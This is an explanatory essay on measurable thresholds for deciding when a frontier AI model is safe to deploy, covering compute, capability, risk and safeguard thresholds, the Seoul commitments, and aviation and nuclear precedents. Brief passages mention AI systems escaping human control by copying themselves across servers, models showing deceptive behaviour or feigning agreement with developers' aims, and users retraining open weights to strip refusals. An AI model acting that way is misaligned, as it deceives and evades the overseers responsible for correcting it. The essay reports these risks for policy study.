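# Science-based thresholds for deciding when a frontier AI model is safe to deploy

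## What does it mean to decide in advance that a model is safe enough?

A science-based threshold for a frontier AI model is a measurable limit, set before the test results are known, at which a company must add protection, wait or stop. Companies, researchers and governments have been proposing such thresholds since 2023 for a short list of dangers: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI systems that automate AI research. The thresholds are meant to support a proactive risk determination, which is a judgement that the risk is acceptable, made before development or deployment goes ahead. (Deployment covers any use of a model, by customers or by the company's own staff.) Companies make some such judgement even if they don't write it down. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out, a company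 that goes ahead necessarily accepts some level of risk, but most companies have never said how much they accept.

### Which models, and which decisions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Koessler and colleagues note that the British government's definition once referred to "today's most advanced models" and that a later version dropped "today's", so a model can stop being a frontier model as more capable ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

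Several decisions about a frontier AI model carry most of the risk. The earliest is whether to start or continue a large training run. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and once they exist somebody can steal them. The next is whether to deploy the model internally, by letting the company's own engineers and automated systems work with it. This decision can be important because a company's internal systems may be more capable than anything it sells. Another is whether to deploy the model externally, usually through an app or a programming interface. The weights then stay on the company's computers, so the company can screen requests, close abusive accounts and withdraw the model if things go badly.

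Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer recall the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain why in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 contributing experts. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them, copy them and post them elsewhere. The developer cannot send fixes to those copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals without the developer seeing it.

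Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They conclude that developers should set lower warning lines for open-weight models, since no monitoring will catch what the tests missed. The judgement that an open-weight model is safe therefore has to be right the first time. Open release also has benefits. It lets outsiders study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and Bengio and colleagues think that for a model with no dangerous abilities, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

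### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a flask of smallpox virus in a freezer or a model that can explain how to grow the virus. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The flask poses a much greater risk in an unlocked garage than in a locked military laboratory, though the hazard is the same. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) follows an older engineering tradition and adds a scenario to the definition of risk, so that anyone stating a risk has to say what happens, how likely it is and what follows.

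A single number does not fully capture both the probability and the severity of a harm. A certain single death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, yet few people would treat them alike. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators who set limits on fatalities mostly use several pairs of probability and severity, which allows them to be stricter about large disasters. Engineers also distinguish the risk before any protection is in place from the residual risk that remains afterwards, and a decision to deploy depends on the residual risk.

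AI companies have no agreed numerical definition of "catastrophic", but the British government's National Risk Register gives a sense of scale. It classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An improbable risk of that kind can still belong on a company's list, provided there is a credible path from the model to the harm.

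### One biology model and four thresholds

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and wants to sell access online. The company finds that the model is unusually good at biology and can troubleshoot a failed virus culture about as well as an experienced laboratory worker. Four kinds of threshold could inform the decision, each based on something different about the model.

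A **compute threshold** is a set amount of computation used in training, above which a model is treated differently. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties to test and secure it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The biology model falls between the two thresholds. Compute is attractive as a measure because a company can calculate it easily and forecast it before training begins.

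But the number of training operations doesn't measure a model's ability in biology. The company could have removed every virology paper from the training data and still reached the same count. A rival with better data and a more efficient method might build a model equally capable in biology with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would fall below both thresholds. Lowering the threshold helps only to a degree, because it may also burden developers unnecessarily, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns about 10²⁴, which it treats as the cautious choice. The count also leaves out the computing a finished model does to answer each question, which developers now increase to get better answers. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

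A **capability threshold** is defined by something dangerous that a model can do. For the biology model, it might be the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a pathogen that could cause mass casualties. The company then runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. This tracks the danger much more closely than counting operations does, and it is easier than estimating the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common kind in company policies, for roughly this reason.

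A capability threshold can establish that harm is possible but not how likely it is, because that also depends on conditions outside the model. An evaluation doesn't measure how many people want to start an epidemic, whether suppliers would sell them the materials, or how quickly hospitals would notice. Koessler and colleagues think this can make the threshold too strict when other barriers would have stopped the harm anyway. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism, that these thresholds govern what the developer must do but barely address who downstream may get hold of the capability.

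A **risk threshold** is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A company might say that its model must not add more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. People outside the company care about this risk, and the same units could be used for cyberattacks and pathogens. But the risk is hard to estimate, partly because nobody has a reliable count of the groups that might attempt an attack. Suppose ten groups a year make a serious attempt, and the model's help raises each group's chance of success by five in a million. The added risk is about 10 × 0.000005, or 1 in 20,000, and the model passes. If there are really thirty such groups, the added risk is about 1 in 6,700 and the same model fails. (All these figures are invented.) Aviation regulators can use such limits because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has hardly any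 such record, and Koessler and colleagues judge current risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision alone.

A **safeguard threshold** is a required level of protection that a company must demonstrate before going ahead. For the biology model, the company might require that skilled attackers, given a fixed number of hours, fail to get a usable set of instructions out of it, and that the stored weights could withstand a criminal gang's attempt to steal them. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, show how this fits with the other lines. Once a company has fixed the risk it will tolerate and the capability at which it will act, the minimum safeguard follows. In the thirty-group case the model adds 1.5 chances in 10,000 against a limit of 1, so the safeguards must stop at least a third of the groups:

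required share stopped = 1 − (tolerated risk ÷ risk without safeguards) = 1 − (1 ÷ 1.5) = 1/3

A safeguard test alone doesn't measure how much harm a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. A model with no dangerous capabilities might fail the test and still harm nobody. A far more capable successor to the biology model might pass and still be too dangerous, because the few attackers who got through would gain much more from it. The result also applies only to the deployment the company tested. If the company later publishes the weights, users can remove many of those safeguards, and the share of groups stopped could fall towards zero.

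### Three ways to reach the judgement

Before testing begins, the company announces what result would hold the biology model back and what protection would allow its release. When the tests finish, someone compares the results with the published wording. Many company policies are if-then commitments, under which the company must have stated safeguards in place or delay work if a model reaches a stated capability.

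In expert judgement, people inside or outside the company look at a particular model, its customers and its safeguards, and decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. They may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include facts that no one thought to put into a rule, but its quality depends heavily on who examines it and whether they are free to reject it.

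A public authority can also make the decision instead of the company. Koessler and colleagues distinguish a regulator that may veto a release from one that has to give permission first. The difference matters when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because a company that hears nothing can release the model unless it needs permission.

Real systems mix all three. Experts have to write the fixed criterion, and a regulator needs either a criterion or experts to decide anything. Test results can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards as a precaution. Those companies used a threshold to decide what to look for, but needed judgement to decide what to do when the results were unclear. Koessler and colleagues would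 combine the approaches deliberately, so that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, without automatically determining whether it can deploy the model.

The alternative to all of these is to react after harm occurs. Courts award damages, companies patch the flaw, and legislators write rules to address what went wrong. This is sensible for many products, and with frontier AI, too, waiting has the advantage of producing better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Waiting is suitable when the harm is small enough to survive and develops slowly enough for people to correct it.

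Compensation for an engineered epidemic would come too late for the dead and could easily exceed what any company owns. Liability may also be hard to establish, because harm is difficult to trace to one design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the person who misuses it. Incident reports and lawsuits can still improve later decisions, so they are compatible with deciding in advance, but for the worst outcomes the decision about whether a model is safe enough has to be made before deployment.

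### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The following month, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause, and OpenAI published its own framework later that year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies jointly promised to publish such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or revised frameworks in 2025. That year, the EU also issued a code of practice to accompany its AI Act, and California passed a law on transparency about such policies. Companies continued to revise their frameworks in 2026. Most notably, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause.

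The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the nearest thing the field has to a common text. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but fairly demanding. Each company undertakes to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. It must assess models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. If no safeguard can keep the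 risk below its thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The commitments let a company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of deployment or some other factor, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Governments may give input "as appropriate". The company sets the thresholds, judges the residual risk and decides whether to proceed, and the commitments provide no penalty if it gets any of this wrong. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. More than two years later, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI was still calling urgently for them, according to Tse and colleagues.

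## Why fix measurable criteria before the results are in?

In most safety-critical industries, engineers decide how much risk they will accept before they assess a product. Ziosi and colleagues describe how ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, places this step in the planning stage. An AI company could instead test the model first and then decide whether the results are good enough. It would know more when it decided, so anyone who wants the criteria fixed first has to explain why deciding with less information would lead to better decisions.

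The explanation that most advocates rely on has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that frontier models could cause are irreversible.
2. Conclusive evidence of those harms comes too late to prevent them.
3. People who stand to gain from a release judge evidence leniently once they have it.
4. A criterion that they wrote earlier, and that outsiders can check, limits this leniency.

If all of this is true, a company should decide, before it sees any results, which ones would stop it from deploying a model. Irreversible harm and late evidence are reasons to act early, but a panel of careful experts could do that without a written criterion. Only the claims about leniency favour a written criterion over good judgement, so they deserve the most scrutiny.

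### Are the harms irreversible?

Some harms from frontier AI clearly cannot be reversed, such as deaths in an epidemic or the theft of model weights. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, add the possibility that people permanently lose control of AI systems that copy themselves across servers around the world. They conclude that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Damage from cyberattacks is easier to reverse, because a company can often restore its systems from backups.

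Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a company holds back a model that would have sped up the search for a cure, patients may die who could have been saved. But a company can end a needless delay as soon as it notices the mistake, whereas noticing that a model has helped cause an epidemic doesn't end the epidemic. The premise therefore supports caution about sudden, very large harms but gives little support for caution about others. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise such commitments in 2023, accepts this limit for risks that build up through many small incidents.

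### Does the evidence come too late?

The argument for fixing criteria in advance depends on evidence of harm coming late and evidence of a dangerous capability coming early enough to act on. If all evidence came too late, the argument would fail, because a threshold would have nothing to measure.

The timing matters because governments face an "evidence dilemma" between acting early and waiting for more evidence. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), waiting could make protection impossible if capabilities jump suddenly.

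*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind tries to handle the dilemma for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company rejects waiting for conclusive evidence ("observe and mitigate") where the harm would be severe. But it acknowledges that early protections are more likely to be counterproductive, because people design them before they know what they are protecting against. It therefore prepares now for dangerous capabilities that it can foresee arising from current methods, even if they don't yet seem likely. It defers more speculative risks, including most of those specific to superintelligence, until there is something to study.

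This compromise depends on Shah and colleagues' stated assumption that capabilities won't jump sharply while computing power and research effort grow steadily. If they're right, a deferred risk will become visible before it is dangerous. But they also think AI systems could greatly speed up AI research, in which case the warning might still come before the danger but leave very few weeks to act. They would respond by using AI to speed up safety research too, though they admit it is hard to predict whether safety research or capabilities research would gain more.

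History gives the premise some support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation and protect industry. But the warnings in both cases were right, and people remember correct warnings better than false alarms. The two cases are also better evidence that industries exploit demands for proof than that proof is unavailable. Casper and colleagues still want regulation to be based on evidence, and they want the first regulations to make companies and governments gather it.

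### Do people who gain from a release judge it leniently?

People can judge results leniently without being dishonest. Suppose a company expects its new biology model to solve about 40% of a set of laboratory problems, and it solves 65%. People then argue that the graders were generous, that a real novice wouldn't know which questions to ask, and that a rival's model scores 60%. All of these points may be true, but nobody would have looked for them if the model had scored 35%, and nobody looks as hard for reasons why 65% might be too low, such as clumsy prompting.

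Before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights came home, officials grew comfortable with the damage. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's later verdict that the fact that this danger had not yet caused a catastrophe "is no guarantee that it will not the next time". The design had never allowed for any erosion of the seals, so if officials had held to that original standard, they would have counted the first damaged seal as a failure.

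*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) observes that food and drug manufacturers may not be the sole judges of their own products' safety. It calls it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set its threshold for cyberattacks, whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed it, and what to do about it. Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as check them. But a company's conflict of interest is a reason to bring in an independent judge, who could weigh the evidence without fixing criteria in advance. When there is no such judge, fixing the criteria early is the second-best protection, and a company can do it immediately on its own.

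### Does writing the criterion down earlier help?

Medicine has come close to testing whether fixing criteria in advance matters. A clinical trial measures many things, and researchers who can choose the main outcome afterwards can nearly always find one that improved. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its main outcome in a public database beforehand, while all 25 later trials had.

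The share of trials that reported a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (2 of 25). Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they might have announced a success in nearly half of the later trials.

Kaplan and Irvin compared trials from before and after 2000, and other things also changed between the two periods. They could rule out some rival explanations. For example, trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs were not compared with stronger treatments. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments, and researchers were also reporting more carefully in general. Evidence from psychology and neuroscience is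 consistent with their result. Some journals in these fields accept a "registered report" based on its plan, before anyone has collected the data, and the review *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* finds that such papers tend to contain fewer positive findings. However, Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, warn that registration alone may not stop selective publication or biased design. Most of the registered cancer trials of that period had never been published.

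So there is decent evidence that committing early restrains researchers. Carrying this over to AI companies runs into three difficulties.

An AI company usually hopes to find that its model can't do the dangerous thing being tested, and a sloppy test makes that result more likely. In a drug trial, by contrast, sloppiness makes it harder to detect the real benefit that researchers hope to find. An AI company could write its criterion years ahead, follow it to the letter, and still get the result it wanted by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The criterion therefore has to specify the effort that goes into the test as well as the score.

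A fixed threshold can also add to the pressure on the people who interpret the test results. Karnofsky later worked at Anthropic, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post on why the company had loosened its commitments, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he attributes the pressure to the rule itself, because a model over the threshold would have forced the company to pause. People could therefore still be lenient when interpreting the results, even though the rule kept them from relaxing the standard.

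Finally, a company can rewrite its own policy, whereas a researcher can't quietly edit an entry in a public trial registry. A public change at least causes the company some embarrassment, so critics who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong went too far when they argued that a promise its author can change at any time is no commitment at all. But fixing criteria in advance guards against leniency much more reliably when someone outside the company holds the text and sees how the company ran the test.

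### If-then commitments and the burden of proof

Two kinds of policy grew out of this argument, and they differ in what happens when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

If-then commitments require safeguards once there is a sign of danger. In Karnofsky's example, that sign, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10%, and imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model has this ability, the company may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A company that can't store the model that securely should not keep it at all.

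Fixing criteria in advance is attractive mainly for political reasons. People disagree sharply about when, if ever, AI will be dangerous, and a conditional promise lets them put off settling that disagreement. Those who expect dangerous models next year expect the promise to produce strong safeguards next year, while those who think the danger is a fantasy expect to pay only for some testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the evaluation organisation that first promoted the idea, made this argument both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Companies also benefit practically, because they can start hiring once they know which safeguards they will need and roughly when. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a commentary that uses METR's earlier name, adds that public promises help other laboratories coordinate and help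 outsiders predict what a company will do.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would apply the same idea to law. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

This agreement is easiest to keep while models are far from the tripwire. As they approach it, optimists who expected to pay only for tests must also pay for security and lose sales, which gives them a strong reason to reopen the question of where the tripwire should be. The two sides also have to trust the same tests, and METR wrote that the plan works "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". Both METR and Karnofsky said from the start that voluntary promises would not be enough and that regulation would have to follow.

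Affirmative safety puts the burden of proof on the developer. Wasil and colleagues borrow the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. In their proposal a regulator names the categories of risk and sets a limit for each, and the developer has to present evidence that it stays below them. Their illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. (They attach no time period to it, and a real limit would need one; what the number ought to be is a separate question.)

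Besides an absence of bad test results, they want evidence that the developer understands how the model works and how training shaped it, along with proof of good information security, a healthy safety culture and plans for emergencies. They concede that some of this evidence doesn't exist yet. When they wrote, research into the inner workings of models had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen the case that a model is safe.

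When tests on a biology model are unclear, as they were for several developers in 2025, a commitment that applies only "if the model has the capability" lets the release go ahead, because nobody has shown that it does. Affirmative safety delays the release until the developer shows that the risk is low. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues support affirmative safety. They reject treating powerful models as "safe unless proven unsafe", partly because tests can miss problems and partly because governments may not develop enough expertise to prove a model unsafe. They add that the burden grows only as capabilities do, since a weak model can't do much and is easy to show safe.

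No developer can prove that a danger is absent. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has a tripwire capability. An affirmative standard therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough, and it needs a measurable criterion as much as an if-then commitment does. In practice the two can be similar, because an if-then commitment can include a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest a model is approaching the threshold. A wide enough buffer puts most of the burden back on the developer.

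### What "science-based" adds

A company can commit in advance to a bad criterion. A science-based criterion must be measurable, outsiders must be able to repeat the measurement and get about the same result, and evidence must link it to harm. The last requirement is the easiest for companies to skip, because a criterion can look rigorous without it.

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% or more on a quiz of 200 multiple-choice biology questions. This is as precise as anyone could ask, and an outsider with the questions could rerun it in an afternoon. To find out whether 80% means anything, researchers recruit novices and give them a laboratory task that resembles the hardest part of making a weapon but uses a harmless microbe. Some get only a search engine, and the others also get help from one of three models. Here are two ways the study might come out,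 with invented numbers:

| Help given to the novices | Quiz score of the model | Novices who finish, outcome one | Novices who finish, outcome two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | – | 10% | 10% |
| Model A | 60% | 11% | 11% |
| Model B | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| Model C | 90% | 11% | 35% |

In outcome one, the quiz measures something that makes no difference in the laboratory. Perhaps the novices fail because they can't tell a contaminated culture from a healthy one, which no multiple-choice question tests. The 80% threshold is then useless, even though it is precise. In outcome two, a high score correlates with a real increase in what novices can do, and the increase becomes large at a score somewhere between 75% and 90%. An 80% threshold is then defensible, although a cautious company would choose 75%.

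Karnofsky describes a way to build this link into the questions from the start. Researchers give novices a chat channel to a human expert, note where the expert's advice makes the difference, and turn those exchanges into questions for the model. He also notes that most tests in use when he wrote were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy quiz probably can't coach anyone through the real task, so a low score is some evidence of safety, while a high score is much weaker evidence of danger.

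Ziosi and colleagues find that the capability thresholds companies use generally aren't tied to concrete scenarios of harm. Without that link, it's hard to justify any particular safeguard or to say how strong it should be.

### Objections to a particular criterion, and to having any

A useful way to sort the objections is to ask whether a better-written criterion would answer them.

One objection is that criteria age quickly, though rewriting them could mostly solve this. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* itself warned that many of the tests of its day could look ill-conceived within a year or two. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or feigns agreement with its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done all or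 nearly all of the things on its list, so companies should pause. Another reading is that the signs on the list turned out to be less alarming than they sounded. A criterion written afterwards can't settle which reading is right, because someone who already wants a pause can pick signs that have already appeared. But the example does show that a vague phrase like "looks like deceptive behaviour" fails when people need to apply it.

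The usual reply is to revise the criteria on a schedule. Karnofsky (2024) goes further in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that releasing rough versions early and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of committing in advance, because a company that can revise its criteria whenever it likes can also revise them when the results are bad. METR asked that changes not be rushed or opaque. Companies could achieve much of this by applying each new criterion to the next model and not to one whose results they have already seen.

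A company can also meet a criterion without achieving its aim. A model's training data may have included the test questions or very similar ones, in which case its score doesn't reflect what it can do. Staff who think a safeguard requirement is unreasonable can satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Keeping the questions secret helps keep them out of training data, and tests about biological weapons have to be secret anyway, because a good one could also serve as a set of instructions. But secret questions are hard for outsiders to check. The solution is probably to have an independent body hold the questions and run the test, which again makes the criterion depend on someone outside the company.

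A fixed threshold could also stop beneficial models. METR wanted tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, but admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. When dangerous models are rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one new model in twenty is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of twenty models, it will flag on average 0.9 dangerous ones and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two flags in three are false.

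How much this matters depends on what happens when a model is flagged. If the model is banned, a great deal is lost, especially since METR expects skill with biological weapons to come alongside skill in medical research. If the developer instead improves security and filters certain requests, most customers will hardly notice. Open-weight models are harder to handle because the developer can't rely on a filter and may have to choose between releasing the weights and withholding them. Karnofsky allows that some risks might justify stricter safeguards on closed models but not withholding an open one.

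One objection is that companies compete, so if careful ones stop at the threshold and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will end up with the most capable models. METR's answer was an escape clause that lets a company continue if it says openly that doing so is no longer safe. Because the problem is that only some companies commit, a better threshold wouldn't help, but binding every company to the same one would solve it.

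False assurance is a harder problem because better wording would not fix it. People tend to take "below the threshold" to mean "safe", when it means only that one test did not find one danger. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, and that a model may gain abilities after testing when users give it new tools. They therefore want large safety margins. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave these margins out, even though the EU's code of practice calls for them. A company can reduce the problem by treating its criteria as necessary for release but not sufficient.

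No criterion can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky concedes this, but replies that many different threats call for the same few protections. He is right that strong security around a model's weights would help against thieves, whatever they planned to do with the model, but it would do little about dangers that arise from everyday use by the company's own customers or staff.

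## How much risk is acceptable, and who should say?

A company that commits in advance to a limit on harm has to choose a number, and the reasons for committing early don't determine what it should be. Wasil and colleagues gave 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons as an illustration, but they could as easily have picked a figure ten times higher or lower. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used such numbers for decades.

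### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, the worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that slightly raises the crew's workload may occur about once in 1,000 flight-hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight-hours for a failure that might injure passengers, about once in 10 million for one that might kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aircraft.

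The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the one-in-a-billion figure is calculated. The overall aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of the total risk, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

No manufacturer could test for this directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of individual parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). The method therefore depends on long service records and on independence, and the FAA tells manufacturers to look for causes that could disable both pumps at once. It separately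 requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it treats even a low calculated probability as only part of the evidence.

Where nobody can calculate the probability of a failure, the FAA requires particular design features instead. It exempts escape slides from the probability requirement, for example, because an evacuation can come about in too many ways. A frontier model is more like an escape slide than like equipment whose failure probability can be calculated. The harm depends on who uses the model and for what. An attacker who gets past one safeguard may well have found a way past the next, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would understate the risk.

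Nuclear regulators had to judge risk without a long record of accidents. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how officials at first licensed reactors on the judgement that they posed no undue risk, without working out how much risk remained. They had no method for doing so until 1975. A year later, the regulator's advisory committee proposed a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, where "serious" meant about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

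In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million. The policy applied the same fraction to cancer. It was not a regulation, and NRC (1997) notes that it contained no number for damage to the reactor core. According to NRC (2000), the advisory committee recommended in 1998 that the commission make core damage a fundamental goal, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

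Reactor engineers can estimate such figures because they can trace an accident back to its causes and forward to its consequences, and they know how often the valves and pumps involved fail. This method is the more hopeful precedent for AI because it doesn't require a history of catastrophes. But nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps between a model's answer and an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack.

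Regulators who worry especially about large accidents often draw the limit as a curve, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the permitted frequency up the side. The Dutch nuclear regulator's curve allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ N² per year:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest permitted probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
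|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

An accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. If the regulator cared only about expected deaths, ten times as rare would be enough, and the last column would stay constant.

### Two policies with the same expected deaths

To see what is at stake in the shape of that curve, imagine that a company can release its biology model under either of two policies (the figures are invented). Policy A gives hobbyists wide access, with a 1-in-10 chance each year that someone poisons 100 people. Policy B admits only professional laboratories, but leaves a one-in-a-million chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million. Each policy comes to 10 expected deaths a year:

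A: 0.1 × 100 = 10

B: 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10

Under policy A, the chance of at least one poisoning over ten years is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The company would notice a poisoning and could then tighten access. Under policy B, almost certainly nobody would die in that time, so the company would get no warning before an epidemic started.

Anyone who looks only at expected deaths has to be indifferent between the two. The American advisory committee did not want to be, and in 1980 it proposed giving large accidents extra weight, with what the NRC history calls a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent on the number of deaths, that coefficient makes policy B ten times as bad as policy A:

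A: 0.1 × 100^1.2 ≈ 25

B: 0.000001 × 10,000,000^1.2 ≈ 251

The Dutch curve implies an exponent of 2, which makes policy B 100,000 times as bad. Testing the biology model will not show which exponent is right.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British regulators use two limits on risk. In the nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. Koessler and colleagues trace the rule to a 1974 British law and report that shipping, aerospace and American nuclear regulation have since adopted it. Its great merit is that an operator must keep reducing risk after getting below the upper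 limit. Critics say it is vague and leads to excessive caution.

A misuse filter might cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the filter would save 0.05 expected lives a year, at $400 million per life. The American committee of 1980 proposed spending up to $5 million per early death averted, so by that standard, even allowing for inflation, the company could decline to install the filter. If the attack would kill 10 million people, the filter would save 500 expected lives a year at $40,000 each, and the company would have to install it.

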